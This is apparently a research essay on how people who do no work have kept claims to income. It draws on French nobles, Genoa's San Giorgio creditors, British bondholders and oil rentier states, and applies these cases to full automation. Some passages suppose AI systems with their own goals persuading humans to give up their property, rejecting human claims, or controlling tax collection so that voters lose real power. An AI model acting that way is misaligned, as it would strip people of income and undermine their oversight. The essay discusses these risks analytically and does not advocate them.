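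The second process, in which owners themselves stop believing the justification, is harder to see because they rarely announce it. Eighteenth-century kings and nobles read the best writers of their time. Most of these writers were not great nobles, and many wanted to reduce their readers' privileges and convinced some of them. In 1784 aristocrats crowded into a Paris theatre to see *The Marriage of Figaro*, in which a valet says that his master took the trouble to be born and nothing more. On the night of 4 August 1789, two noblemen, the Vicomte de Noailles and the Duc d'Aiguillon, led the National Assembly towards abolishing feudal dues.

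Persuasion probably weakened some owners' resistance when they were already under pressure, but it seldom made a whole class give up its income. Peasants were burning country houses when French nobles renounced their feudal dues on the night of 4 August 1789, so the nobles' reading alone may not explain their decision. Noailles was also a younger son with little land to lose. Aiguillon is a better example of persuasion because he was one of the richest landowners in France, though he too asked for compensation. Ricardo had bought a country estate, yet he argued for cheaper grain imports that would have lowered his own rents. In 1909, however, the peers voted against the budget by 350 to 75, although Mill's arguments had been in print for sixty years.

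The two processes can also reinforce each other. As Morgan recounts, Keynes argued in 1919 that European capitalism had rested on an unstable psychology, in which workers accepted a small share of output and owners put off consuming their large one. Workers could tolerate profits that went into new railways. Keynes thought workers learned from the First World War that they could consume more, while owners learned that saving might be pointless, since they might not live to enjoy the money. Once owners spent freely, workers had less reason to keep believing that profits benefited everyone.

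Whether something similar could happen to human owners depends partly on who writes what they read. Voltaire may have owed some of his success at court to a shortage of equally witty writers on the other side. Under full automation, good writing would cost almost nothing. If AI systems had goals of their own and produced most of the world's books, films and conversation, they might persuade people to give up their property, one of the routes Kulveit and colleagues fear. But groups defending human ownership might need only a small fraction of the total budget to make an equally entertaining case, and their audience would start out sympathetic. Voltaire may also have won because he was right about many things. Human owners could likewise change their minds one day if they heard a good argument that AI systems deserve a share.

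### The arguments left to people who do no work

If AI systems obey whoever commands them, people with passive claims have to justify those claims to other people, perhaps only to the few who give the commands. If AI systems have goals and holdings of their own, people have to persuade the AI systems too, and an argument that works on one audience may not work on the other.

The most obvious argument for a human claim to AI's output is that humans built the AI. Between humans, this resembles Locke's argument that whoever gathers acorns owns them through that labour, and it favors the few people who designed the systems or paid for them. Everyone else would need a separate reason. The argument is harder to make to an AI system. Locke could claim the grass his horse ate because a horse is not a person, and the turf his servant cut because the servant had agreed to work for him. An AI system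 with its own goals might reasonably say that it was neither a horse nor a hired servant. If it counted as a person, Locke's premise would make it the owner of its own labour, and the argument would then support its claim against the human one.

More people could claim to have helped create the training data, meaning the text and pictures from which AI systems learned. But some contributed a great deal and others nothing, and the claim is hard to pass on for ever. Tawney put copyright among the kinds of property that reward work, and noted that it expires. Paine argued more broadly that nobody alone on an island could get rich, so personal property is "the effect of society" and its owners owe part of it back. His argument covers a farmer who never posted anything online but helped to feed those who did. It might persuade other people, who share the same history, but an AI system would have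 to accept that it owed something to the descendants of people who had never intended to help it.

Paine's argument from birthright does not require recipients to have contributed anything. He reasoned that the earth was common property before farming began. Farmers deserve the value they added, but every landowner owes the community a ground-rent for the land itself. He proposed to pay everyone £15 at 21, as compensation for this lost inheritance, and £10 a year from 50. Rich and poor alike would qualify, because the payment was "not charity but a right".

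The money would come from estates. Paine put England's national capital at £1,300 million and assumed that all of it changed hands at death every thirty years, or about £43.3 million a year. He would charge 10 percent on the £30 million that went to direct heirs and about 20 percent on the rest, raising about £5.7 million a year. The two payments would cost £5.35 million, and the remainder would support younger people who were blind or disabled. He chose to collect at death because, he argued, the giver loses nothing and the heir gives up only a monopoly that nobody had a right to.

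The argument from birthright is the most promising one to make to other humans, because automation does not weaken it. A person who does no work has been shut out of the common land just as much as a labourer. *Thomas Paine’s Agrarian Justice and the Birth of Egalitarian Discourse* separates this natural right to land from two other arguments in *Agrarian Justice*, compensation for the victims of progress and appeals to usefulness. The appeal to usefulness was partly a warning to the rich to share their wealth or risk revolution. People whose machines could put down any revolt would have less reason to heed that warning, so the claim of right would have to persuade them on its own.

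The birthright argument faces a different problem when humans make it to AI systems, because Paine's reasoning seems to give every newcomer an equal share of an earth that nobody made. If 8 billion people divided the common fund equally with 792 billion copies of AI systems, humanity would receive 1 percent of it. Humans could answer that they were here first, but Paine could hardly have supported them, since he was defending people born after others had already taken the land.

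The remaining justification is need. Locke begins his chapter on property with everyone's right, once born, to preservation, and so to food and drink. This right doesn't depend on who built what, and it covers children and the sick. But need justifies only enough to live on, which might be a tiny part of what an automated economy produces, and it gives people no say over the rest. Humans already accept the principle when they pay for hospitals and poor relief. AI systems would accept it only if they cared what happened to people, either because their makers had succeeded in making them care or because they had come to care on their own.

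Property might survive as a convention even if no one believes it is morally justified. Otherwise, legitimacy would protect human incomes only if those able to stop the payments accepted birthright or need as a reason to continue them, even when they had nothing to fear from the recipients.

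## Public creditors who controlled the taxes that paid them

A state that owes money also makes the laws and commands the police, so it can stop paying its creditors if it wants to. Holders of government debt have rarely relied on a belief that they deserve their income, and in some places they protected themselves by gaining control over the state.

### Why a government can refuse to pay

Creditors can take a private borrower's house if the borrower stops paying, but courts rarely let them seize a government's property. A government can promise its creditors the income from a particular tax, but *Sovereign collateral* points out that the government can later repeal the law that made the promise. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, found that most central theories of government debt, in both economics and law, start from this inability to make a binding promise.

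The usual reason a government pays anyway is that it will want to borrow again. Suppose a king owes 100 and expects to gain 8 a year from being able to raise new loans. If he discounts the future at 5 percent a year, being able to borrow is worth 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160 to him today, so he pays. If a war then breaks out and he might lose his throne, he cares much less about later years. At a discount rate of 20 percent, being able to borrow is worth only 40 to him, so he defaults.

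North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that this was a common problem in early modern Europe, where rulers often broke their agreements under the strain of major wars. A ruler also had less reason to repay one lender if another was available. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a religious order, under similar circumstances.

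A government that defaults may not need to borrow again, because it can keep the money it owes as a reserve for the next emergency. Fratianni (2006), in *Debito pubblico, reputazione e tutele dei creditori*, reviews economic models in which the fear of losing future loans is too weak to prevent default, so lenders need a heavier penalty. Fratianni's example is Philip II of Spain, who stopped paying his short-term loans in 1575. Philip's Genoese bankers responded by refusing to transfer money to the Netherlands, where he was fighting a war.

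Philip defaulted on his short-term loans, which he owed mainly to foreign bankers, but he kept paying the long-term bonds that his own subjects held. Fratianni attributes this to the power of the Spanish elite, the close ties between bondholders and the people who received the taxes, and an active market in the bonds.

### Limits on the ruler, or power for the lenders

There are two main accounts of why some governments became reliable borrowers. North and Weingast attribute this to limits on the executive, using England as their example. The early Stuart kings raised most of their loans by threat and repaid when it suited them. In 1604–05 James I borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and still owed £20,363 of it at the end of 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament represented wealthy people,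 so it had little reason to agree to a default.

Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in the nine years after 1688. According to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, which summarises North and Weingast's data, the interest rate on this debt fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1739. But a fall spread over 46 years could have many causes. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) reports that critics see no sharp improvement in interest rates after 1688 and date the most important reforms earlier. Cox still thinks the revolution was a turning point, but credits different reforms.

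In *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, the political scientist David Stasavage (2015) accepts that institutions mattered but argues that states borrowed most cheaply when those institutions favoured lenders over the people whose taxes repaid the loans. An assembly can restrain a king and still vote for default if its members pay the taxes and own none of the debt.

His evidence covers 31 European states between 1250 and 1750. Self-governing cities began to borrow long term in the thirteenth century, often by selling annuities, which paid the buyer a fixed sum every year. Monarchs mostly had to rely on expensive short-term loans until about 1500. The Bardi, a family of Italian bankers, charged Edward III of England an effective interest rate of about 26 percent between 1328 and 1332. Even after kings began to borrow long term, they typically paid about two percentage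 points more than city-states.

Cities differed from kingdoms in many other ways, so Stasavage also compared the same cities at different times. A city's interest rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower when merchants, the main lenders, held more than half the seats on its council. This is a very large effect to draw from 73 observations, each covering half a century. A sudden economic crisis might also have both driven merchants out of power and frightened lenders. Stasavage tried to allow for this by including each city's population, which would probably fall in a crisis, and the result hardly changed.

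Cities raised most of their revenue from taxes on everyday goods, so poorer residents paid much of the interest that went to merchants. These residents understood how the arrangement worked. After a popular revolt in Genoa in 1339, the new regime quickly burned the official list of the city's creditors. In Basel in 1402, a rebel leader proposed going from house to house to destroy the annuity contracts.

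Larger states tried to copy the cities, with mixed results. The Dutch Republic paid only about 3 percent interest in the early seventeenth century, and the merchants who bought its debt also sat in the assemblies that set its taxes. Castile still paid more than 6 percent in 1598. Its urban elites bought royal annuities and could veto taxes, but they never controlled spending.

In France, an assembly made things worse for creditors. From 1522 the crown sold annuities at 8.33 percent through the city government of Paris, and after 1561 it sold more than it could afford. In 1576 the king asked the Estates General, the national assembly, for new taxes to keep up the payments. Most of the creditors lived in Paris, and the provincial majority refused to send them money. It suggested instead that the king keep half of the annuity payments for himself.

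England came close to the same conflict after 1688. The Whig party included London merchants who owned government debt, while the Tories were mostly landowners, who owned little of it but paid the land tax that serviced it. Between 1688 and 1715, the interest rate on new government debt rose and fell with the size of the Tory majority in the House of Commons. Robert Walpole, who led the government from 1721, won over many of the landowners by cutting the land tax and relying more on taxes on goods. These customs and excise duties supplied 72 percent of tax revenue between 1714 and 1742, up from 33 and 43 percent in the two previous wars. Creditors became safer partly because more of the cost of the debt fell on people who could not vote.

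### The Casa di San Giorgio

Genoa's creditors took over much of the state that owed them money, more than any other creditors in Europe did. Taviani's *The Making of the Modern Corporation* (2022) traces the history of their organisation, the Casa di San Giorgio, from its foundation in 1407.

Before then, the city government, the Commune, had raised money by promising groups of lenders the income from a particular tax, such as the duty on salt. It divided each loan into shares with a face value of 100 lire, which their owners could sell. By 1407 there were many such loans, and some of the contractors who collected the taxes had failed to hand over the money, so the city's French governor, Boucicaut, put most of the loans under San Giorgio. According to Fratianni, San Giorgio replaced loans that paid 8 to 10 percent with its own shares, which paid 7 percent. From 1420 the payment varied with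 the tax revenue, much as a company's dividend varies with its profits.

San Giorgio also acquired the taxes. It took over 44 when it was founded and held 75 by 1539, and it sold private contractors the right to collect them. The money went from the contractors to the creditors without passing through the Commune, so the creditors no longer had to ask the Commune to pay them.

Instead, the Commune had to ask the creditors. It was entitled to a tax of one florin a year on each share, which brought in about 70,000 to 100,000 lire in most years, when the government's whole yearly budget was about 80,000 lire. The Commune often wanted the money years before it was due, and San Giorgio would advance it at a discount. In 1450 San Giorgio's council argued about one such request for seven months and agreed only after a serious plague had broken out.

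All male citizens could vote in the Commune, but in San Giorgio only men with a substantial number of shares could help choose the eight directors, called Protectors. The Commune's remaining direct tax ended in 1490. San Giorgio raised its taxes on goods by 5 percent and from then on covered about two-thirds of the expenses the direct tax had paid for. Taviani argues that this broke the link between paying taxes and having a say in how the government spent them.

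San Giorgio also ruled territories from 1446 to 1562. The first was the Tuscan town of Pietrasanta, which the Commune gave up to repay a debt. San Giorgio later took over Famagusta in Cyprus, the Black Sea port of Caffa, the island of Corsica and several towns near Genoa, largely because the Commune could not afford to defend them. It appointed governors and had the power to try and punish the inhabitants. In 1562 it returned the territories it still held to the Republic, the Commune's successor. The Republic took on the cost of the fortresses, and San Giorgio kept the salt tax.

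The creditors' power did not protect each of them equally. Under San Giorgio's rules, nobody could confiscate a share, even from a traitor. But in 1443 Raffaele Adorno, the doge who headed the Commune, demanded the shares of a rival family, the Fregoso. San Giorgio seems to have resisted for about five months and then registered 23,210 lire of the family's shares as confiscated.

The dividend also fell from 7 percent to about 3 percent by the 1460s, and payments came late, with the one for 1453 arriving in 1456. Fratianni concludes that shareholders accepted lower returns than they could have earned on comparable investments abroad in exchange for a lower risk of default.

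Taviani doubts that Genoa fits Stasavage's theory as neatly as Stasavage believes. The price of San Giorgio's shares rose when the king of France took control of the city in 1458 and when the duke of Milan did in 1464. It fell during revolts against foreign rulers. Investors seem to have cared about order as well as their own power, and San Giorgio may have weakened that order. Giovanni Capello, a notary in the Commune's finance office, told the duke of Milan in the 1460s that governments in Genoa were short-lived because the city had two kingdoms, one in the government palace and one in San Giorgio.

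Rule by lenders may also have harmed such cities more slowly. In *Small States, Big Credit?*, an interview with Novak and Slauter (2012), Stasavage suggests that merchant oligarchies kept out newcomers who might have brought new technologies. He uses the term "rentier-republics" for the many city-states that stayed independent long after losing their economic importance. He offers this as speculation and did not test it in his book.

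San Giorgio lasted for almost four centuries, but its control over Genoa's taxes could not protect it from a foreign army. Revolutionaries with French support overthrew the old Republic in 1797, and the new government took over San Giorgio's taxes. Napoleon annexed Genoa in 1805 and closed San Giorgio.

### Britain after 1815

The wars against Napoleon left the British government with a debt of about twice annual national income. Interest took roughly half of the government's revenue during the 1820s. Around 300,000 people held government bonds, mostly in London and the south of England. Most received less than £100 a year in interest, though large holders owned much of the debt. Little more than a tenth of adult men could vote, and they usually needed property to qualify.

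Parliament treated the bondholders generously. In 1816 MPs abolished the wartime income tax against the government's wishes, so the state relied mainly on taxes on goods such as beer, sugar, tea and soap. People without a vote therefore paid much of the interest. Britain also returned to the gold standard in 1821. Prices had been falling, so people who had lent during the wartime inflation received interest that bought more than they could have expected.

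The journalist William Cobbett demanded that the state pay bondholders less. David Ricardo, who had made his fortune dealing in government loans, wanted to pay off the whole debt within a few years through a special tax on property. Parliament adopted neither proposal.

If the bondholders had been safe mainly because other people couldn't vote, their risk should have grown as the franchise widened. About a fifth of adult men in England and Wales could vote after the Reform Act of 1832, and about 60 percent of men in the United Kingdom could vote after further reforms in 1867 and 1884.

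Stasavage found signs of such trouble across Europe. He studied government bond yields (yearly interest as a percentage of the market price) in eleven countries between 1789 and 1913. Making ministers answer to parliament was associated with lower yields only where fewer than half of adult men could vote. In such a country, a yield that started at 6 percent would eventually fall to about 5 percent. Where ministers answered to parliament and most men could vote, yields were higher than where neither was true.

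Britain does not fit this pattern well. Stasavage cites research by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that British bond yields rose temporarily around the 1832 reform but reacted less to the reforms of 1867 and 1884. In the late 1890s, when most men could vote, those yields were below 2.5 percent, their lowest level up to then.

One reason is that the debt had become easier to bear. The government repaid only a modest part of it, but the economy grew so much that by 1913 the debt was between a quarter and a third of national income. Interest took about a tenth of public spending. The government had also brought back the income tax in 1842, so richer people paid more of the cost. More people also had a stake in the debt, because the Post Office Savings Bank, which opened in 1861, lent its deposits to the state. A default would have hurt millions of small savers.

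The First World War tested these arrangements again. It pushed the debt back above a full year's national income, and from 1918 almost all men and most women over 30 could vote. The Labour Party campaigned for a special tax on large fortunes to repay the debt, but never enacted it. Governments kept paying the interest and recovered part of it through taxes, which took more than half of the highest incomes. In 1932 the government also persuaded most holders of its largest war loan, worth about £2 billion, to accept 3.5 percent interest instead of 5. It had the legal right to repay them, and market rates were low, so this was not a default. Inflation later eroded much of what bondholders had left.

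British bondholders lost their political privileges over about a century, but the state kept paying them. North and Weingast's explanation still fits, since no king or minister could have cancelled the debt alone. But the parliaments of the 1920s could have cancelled it, and many of their voters owned no bonds. One strong reason they did not was that British governments expected to fight more wars and wanted to be able to borrow for them. Many voters also believed that a state should keep its promises, and we cannot tell from the British case how much each reason mattered.

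### Votes and loans under full automation

Public creditors therefore had protection both because they, or people who shared their interests, helped decide on taxes and because the state needed to borrow again. Full automation would affect these two protections differently.

A fully automated state might still want loans, for example to build power stations before the tax revenue from them arrived. But AI-run firms could lend it the money, or it could live on its own income, as some oil states do. People who owned shares would have some wealth to lend, but they might be unable to withhold it. A Genoese merchant could hide his coins, move his goods abroad or stop trading, whereas a shareholder under full automation would own an entry in a register kept by AI systems, which the state could alter. In the earlier example, the gain from borrowing again from these people would fall from 8 a year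 to almost nothing, so even a very patient ruler would have no financial reason to pay the 100.

The state's need for loans might still help people indirectly if AI systems owned assets and lent to it, because the government would have to keep their trust. Human bondholders would be protected too only if the state could not default on them separately. Philip II defaulted on his foreign bankers while still paying his Spanish bondholders, so it would matter whether people and AI systems held the same bonds and traded them freely with each other.

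Humans could keep the vote even if nobody needed their money. If AI systems obeyed whoever commanded them, human voters could tax AI-run firms and pay themselves an income, as long as the commanders accepted the result. If AI systems had goals and holdings of their own, they might pay nearly all the taxes and have no vote. They would resemble the Genoese who burned the list of creditors in 1339. Giving AI systems the vote might remove that grievance, but they could easily outnumber human voters and set the taxes themselves.

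People already disagree about whether humans should keep such decisions. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

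According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called the suggestion that he favoured surrendering human free will "absurd" and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. So all three leaders publicly supported human control, and the opposite view came from employees whom Axios did not name.

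Amodei also distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Taxation is hard to classify this way. Setting a tax rate is part of governing, but collecting the tax can also confer power, even though it looks like a task. San Giorgio gained much of its power over the Commune because it received the taxes first. Voters who set the rates but left AI systems to value the firms, collect the money and keep the accounts could end up like the Commune, legally entitled to decide but with no income except what the collectors agreed to hand over. Their votes would protect their incomes only if they could check the accounts and replace a collector that refused to pay.

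## Citizens who live on resource rents

Genoa's Commune had to keep its creditors happy because they collected the taxes, but a government that sells oil to foreigners may not need money from anyone at home. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on external income, instead of taxing its citizens, a rentier state. Many of its citizens also live passively on this income, through cheap fuel, undemanding government jobs or yearly cheques. They come closer than any other modern population to living on output they did not produce. Some of these states have treated their people far better than others.

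### A government that does not need to tax

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. Payments from foreigners, mostly for oil, went straight to Iran's government, so it could grow without taxing its citizens. Mahdavy observed that this made the government independent of its citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

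*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines a rentier state more fully, as one where rents dominate the economy and come largely from abroad, only a few people produce them, and the government is their main recipient. At the time, 2 to 3 percent of workers in the Arab oil states produced and distributed the oil, which supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue.

The foreign source matters because landlords who live on domestic rent depend on other people in the country to work, and those people can strike or revolt. Oil sold abroad can support a whole country that produces little else. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, distinguished between production states and allocation states. Production states live on taxes and so need their people to prosper, while allocation states only have to decide how to distribute their income.

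The political part of the theory draws on European history, in which rulers who wanted taxes had to listen to assemblies. On this view, a government that doesn't tax its citizens has no need to bargain with them. Beblawi thought that people who paid virtually no taxes were "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The political scientist John Waterbury disagreed. According to Michael Ross's study of oil and democracy, Waterbury found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led to demands for representation. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. If he is right, low taxes cannot fully explain why the region has so few democracies.

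### Oil and democracy since the 1970s

Ross (2001) tested the theory statistically in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's score on a ten-point democracy scale with its fuel exports five years earlier, and allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's previous score. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035 points. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where the share was about 45 percent, therefore lost roughly 1.5 points.

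Oil harmed democracy more in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field that exports $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income is $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if its income is $8,000. Ross also found that states that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Adding taxes to the model reduced oil's apparent effect by 17 percent, so the lack of taxation seems to explain a small part of that effect.

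Most of this evidence comes from comparing different countries, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times. Haber and Menaldo (2007) based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on such comparisons. They followed countries from before they became major producers, in some cases from the early nineteenth century, and matched them with similar neighbours. Venezuela and Colombia, for example, were both poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. They concluded that oil and minerals had no general effect on democracy in either direction. But their case studies had to leave out Kuwait because it was already a major oil producer when it became independent.

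Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced effect since about 1980. Foreign companies had collected much of the profit until governments took over the industry. Lall, who used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross.

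*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores were about nine percentage points above the general trend among oil producers. The timing of a peak is hard to foresee, so politics is less likely to have caused the decline in production.

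Smith and Waldner still think any resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They add that the small Gulf states distort the sample, because the sample includes only the principalities that survived as separate countries. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the existing studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy overall, but that the effect varied considerably between regions and institutions. There is better evidence that oil money has helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s than that it turns democracies into autocracies.

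None of this settles whether the citizens get paid. An autocrat can be generous, and an elected government can lose the money.

### Kuwait and Qatar

Before they had oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on merchants, who paid duties on trade and expected a say in return. Jill Crystal, whose research Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to these merchants. The rulers still shared the money. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families to give them a stake in the new state, at prices that, according to Beblawi, had little to do with the land's market value. The state then gave ordinary citizens free schools, free health care and government jobs, and about four in five working Kuwaitis now work for it.

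Citizens make up less than a third of Kuwait's roughly 5 million residents and about a tenth of Qatar's. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work and can rarely become citizens. Neither country taxes personal income.

Citizenship in these countries is therefore a valuable asset. Beblawi describes Kuwaitis who lent their names to foreign businesses for a share of the proceeds. When the government reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, those who did not want the shares sold their right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. After a stock-market crash in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, who included people owed as much as $6.75 million. When citizenship pays more, citizens gain more from keeping other people out, and Beblawi noticed that Gulf states restricted foreigners more tightly as oil income rose in the 1970s.

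The ruler, however, decides who is a citizen. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. It has promised many of these women continued benefits, but they now depend on its goodwill. Qatar has never had a parliament with comparable power and supports its citizens at least as generously, so elections cannot be the main reason that Gulf rulers share resource rents.

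Kuwaitis also depend on foreign protection. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out about seven months later. Kuwait's investments abroad supported the exiled government during the occupation, but the government needed foreign armies to regain the country. Qatar has hosted a large American air base since the early 2000s.

Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, an Emirati academic whose work the Belfer Center (2026) at Harvard discusses, thinks the Gulf states have moved beyond this model. He points out that they have introduced some taxes and own four of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). The Belfer Center disputes his claim that oil is no longer central to their economies. Even if a government replaced its oil income with income from foreign shares, it would need its citizens' taxes no more than before.

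### Nauru, Alaska and Norway

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that once had some of the world's best phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. It became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mines. By the mid-1970s its income per head was among the highest in the world. Nauruans paid no income tax, and workers from other islands and from China did much of the mining. The government had good reasons to share the phosphate income, since Nauruan families owned the phosphate land and parliament had 18 members for a few thousand voters.

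Nauru also saved for when the phosphate would run out. Its trust fund held more than A$1 billion around 1990, but perhaps a tenth of that remained by 2002. Officials had bought hotels and office towers, some at bad prices, and the government had borrowed heavily to cover its deficits and its airline's losses. It also backed a West End musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. In 2004 creditors took control of the island's main properties in Australia. Nauru has since relied heavily on fishing licences and on payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers. Its citizens could vote throughout, and governments often fell, but a change of government could not recover money already lost.

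Alaskans protected their public savings better than the dividends paid from them. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature may not spend. Governor Jay Hammond wanted every resident to receive a dividend from the fund's earnings, so that voters would have a reason to defend the fund from politicians. The first dividend, paid in 1982, was $1,000.

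For more than thirty years the state paid the dividend according to a formula set in law. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which reduced the dividend to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled against them, holding that the state could not pay out the money on the basis of the formula alone. The legislature has to appropriate the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

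Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full Permanent Fund dividend, but legislators mostly refused to pay it. They would have had to cut services, draw more from the fund, or bring back the income tax that the state had abolished in 1980. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, which bought less than a third of what the same sum had bought in 1982. The dividend fell under an elected government, as it competed for money with schools and roads that the same people used.

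Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. Its wealth fund supports public services rather than paying citizens a dividend, as Trammell and Ho note. The fund held more than $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Since 2001, parliament has followed a guideline that limits what the government may spend from the fund to its expected return, which the government now estimates at 3 percent a year. On $1.7 trillion, that is $51 billion a year, or about $9,000 a person.

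The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden stresses that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and little corruption. Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this damage. A parliamentary majority could still drop the spending guideline, which is not part of the constitution. The fund also invests entirely abroad, so Norwegians rely on foreign courts to respect their property.

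### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory of rentier states to AI. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect the first reason to disappear once AI does every job. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies, which would sell mostly to other companies and to the state. Neither governments nor companies would earn anything by educating people or keeping them fed.

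*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, also gives reasons to expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and the people who would work in them, while AI keeps improving. Governments also compete, so one that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

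The point about competition is serious. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78 percent partly because an oil field cannot move to another country, and an AI company often can. The point about oil running out is weaker, at least for people who only want to be paid. They would be better off with a source of income that doesn't run out, as Nauruans would have been if their phosphate had lasted.

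A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected in a comment that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Drago and Laine use as opposite examples, differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions caused their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are more alike. Eibl and Hertog (2024) compare them in *From Rents to Welfare* to ask why some oil rulers are generous. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person per year from its resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

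Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the sultan's fear of the left-wing rebellion he faced in the 1960s and 1970s. He used public services to win people over. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, add that sharing a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect anyone under advanced AI. They argue that a ruler who gives in can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. Oman counts against their first argument, because its government defeated the rebels in the mid-1970s and kept improving its health services for decades. Their second argument is much stronger, because a ruler with automated police might never have to make any concessions.

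### Whether governments stop paying people they do not need

Some writers describe the record of oil states as much worse than it is. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, says that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classifies both as high-income countries, with a yearly GDP per head of very roughly $35,000 and $20,000. GDP per head can hide a great deal of poverty, but a 2018 government survey put the average Saudi household's income at nearly $4,000 a month. Some Saudis are certainly poor, but most live far above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 per person per day.

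The claim does fit Venezuela in its worst recent years. A survey by Venezuelan universities found that about three quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021. But by then the economy had collapsed, and the country had lost most of its output and much of its oil revenue. In the 1970s, when oil money was plentiful, Venezuela was a democracy and one of the richest countries in Latin America. Its people became destitute after the government had ruined the country's source of income, which is closer to what happened in Nauru than to the intelligence curse.

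Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support many people who do not work. Public social spending averages about a fifth of GDP across the OECD, and pensions are the biggest item, but working taxpayers fund most of it. The Gulf states are better evidence that governments can keep supporting citizens without relying on their taxes. They tax their citizens very little and have supported them for more than half a century.

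Drago and Laine are right that a government can lose its financial reason to invest in people, but it may still invest in them. They acknowledge this, listing power as a second reason to care about people and saying that some rentier states build large safety nets. Kuwait, Qatar and Oman have kept investing in their citizens, though Equatorial Guinea has invested little.

### Sharing AI income without needing anyone

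Every government that shared its resource income still depended on people in some way. Kuwait's rulers wanted the support of leading families, Oman's sultan feared rebels, and politicians in Nauru, Alaska and Norway wanted votes. Governments also relied on human officials to pay out the money, and those officials usually received some of it. Full automation could remove most of these reasons to share income, along with the need for taxes.

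If AI systems obeyed whoever commanded them, the commander could decide who was a citizen, as Kuwait's emir does. People's income would then be safe only if the commander wanted to support them for their own sake, or if voters could still replace the commander. Norway's history suggests making the rules before the money arrives. The United States still raises more than four-fifths of its federal revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, so its voters have some of the leverage that Norwegians had in 1969. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its example doesn't show whether such rules would survive once a government stopped needing its people.

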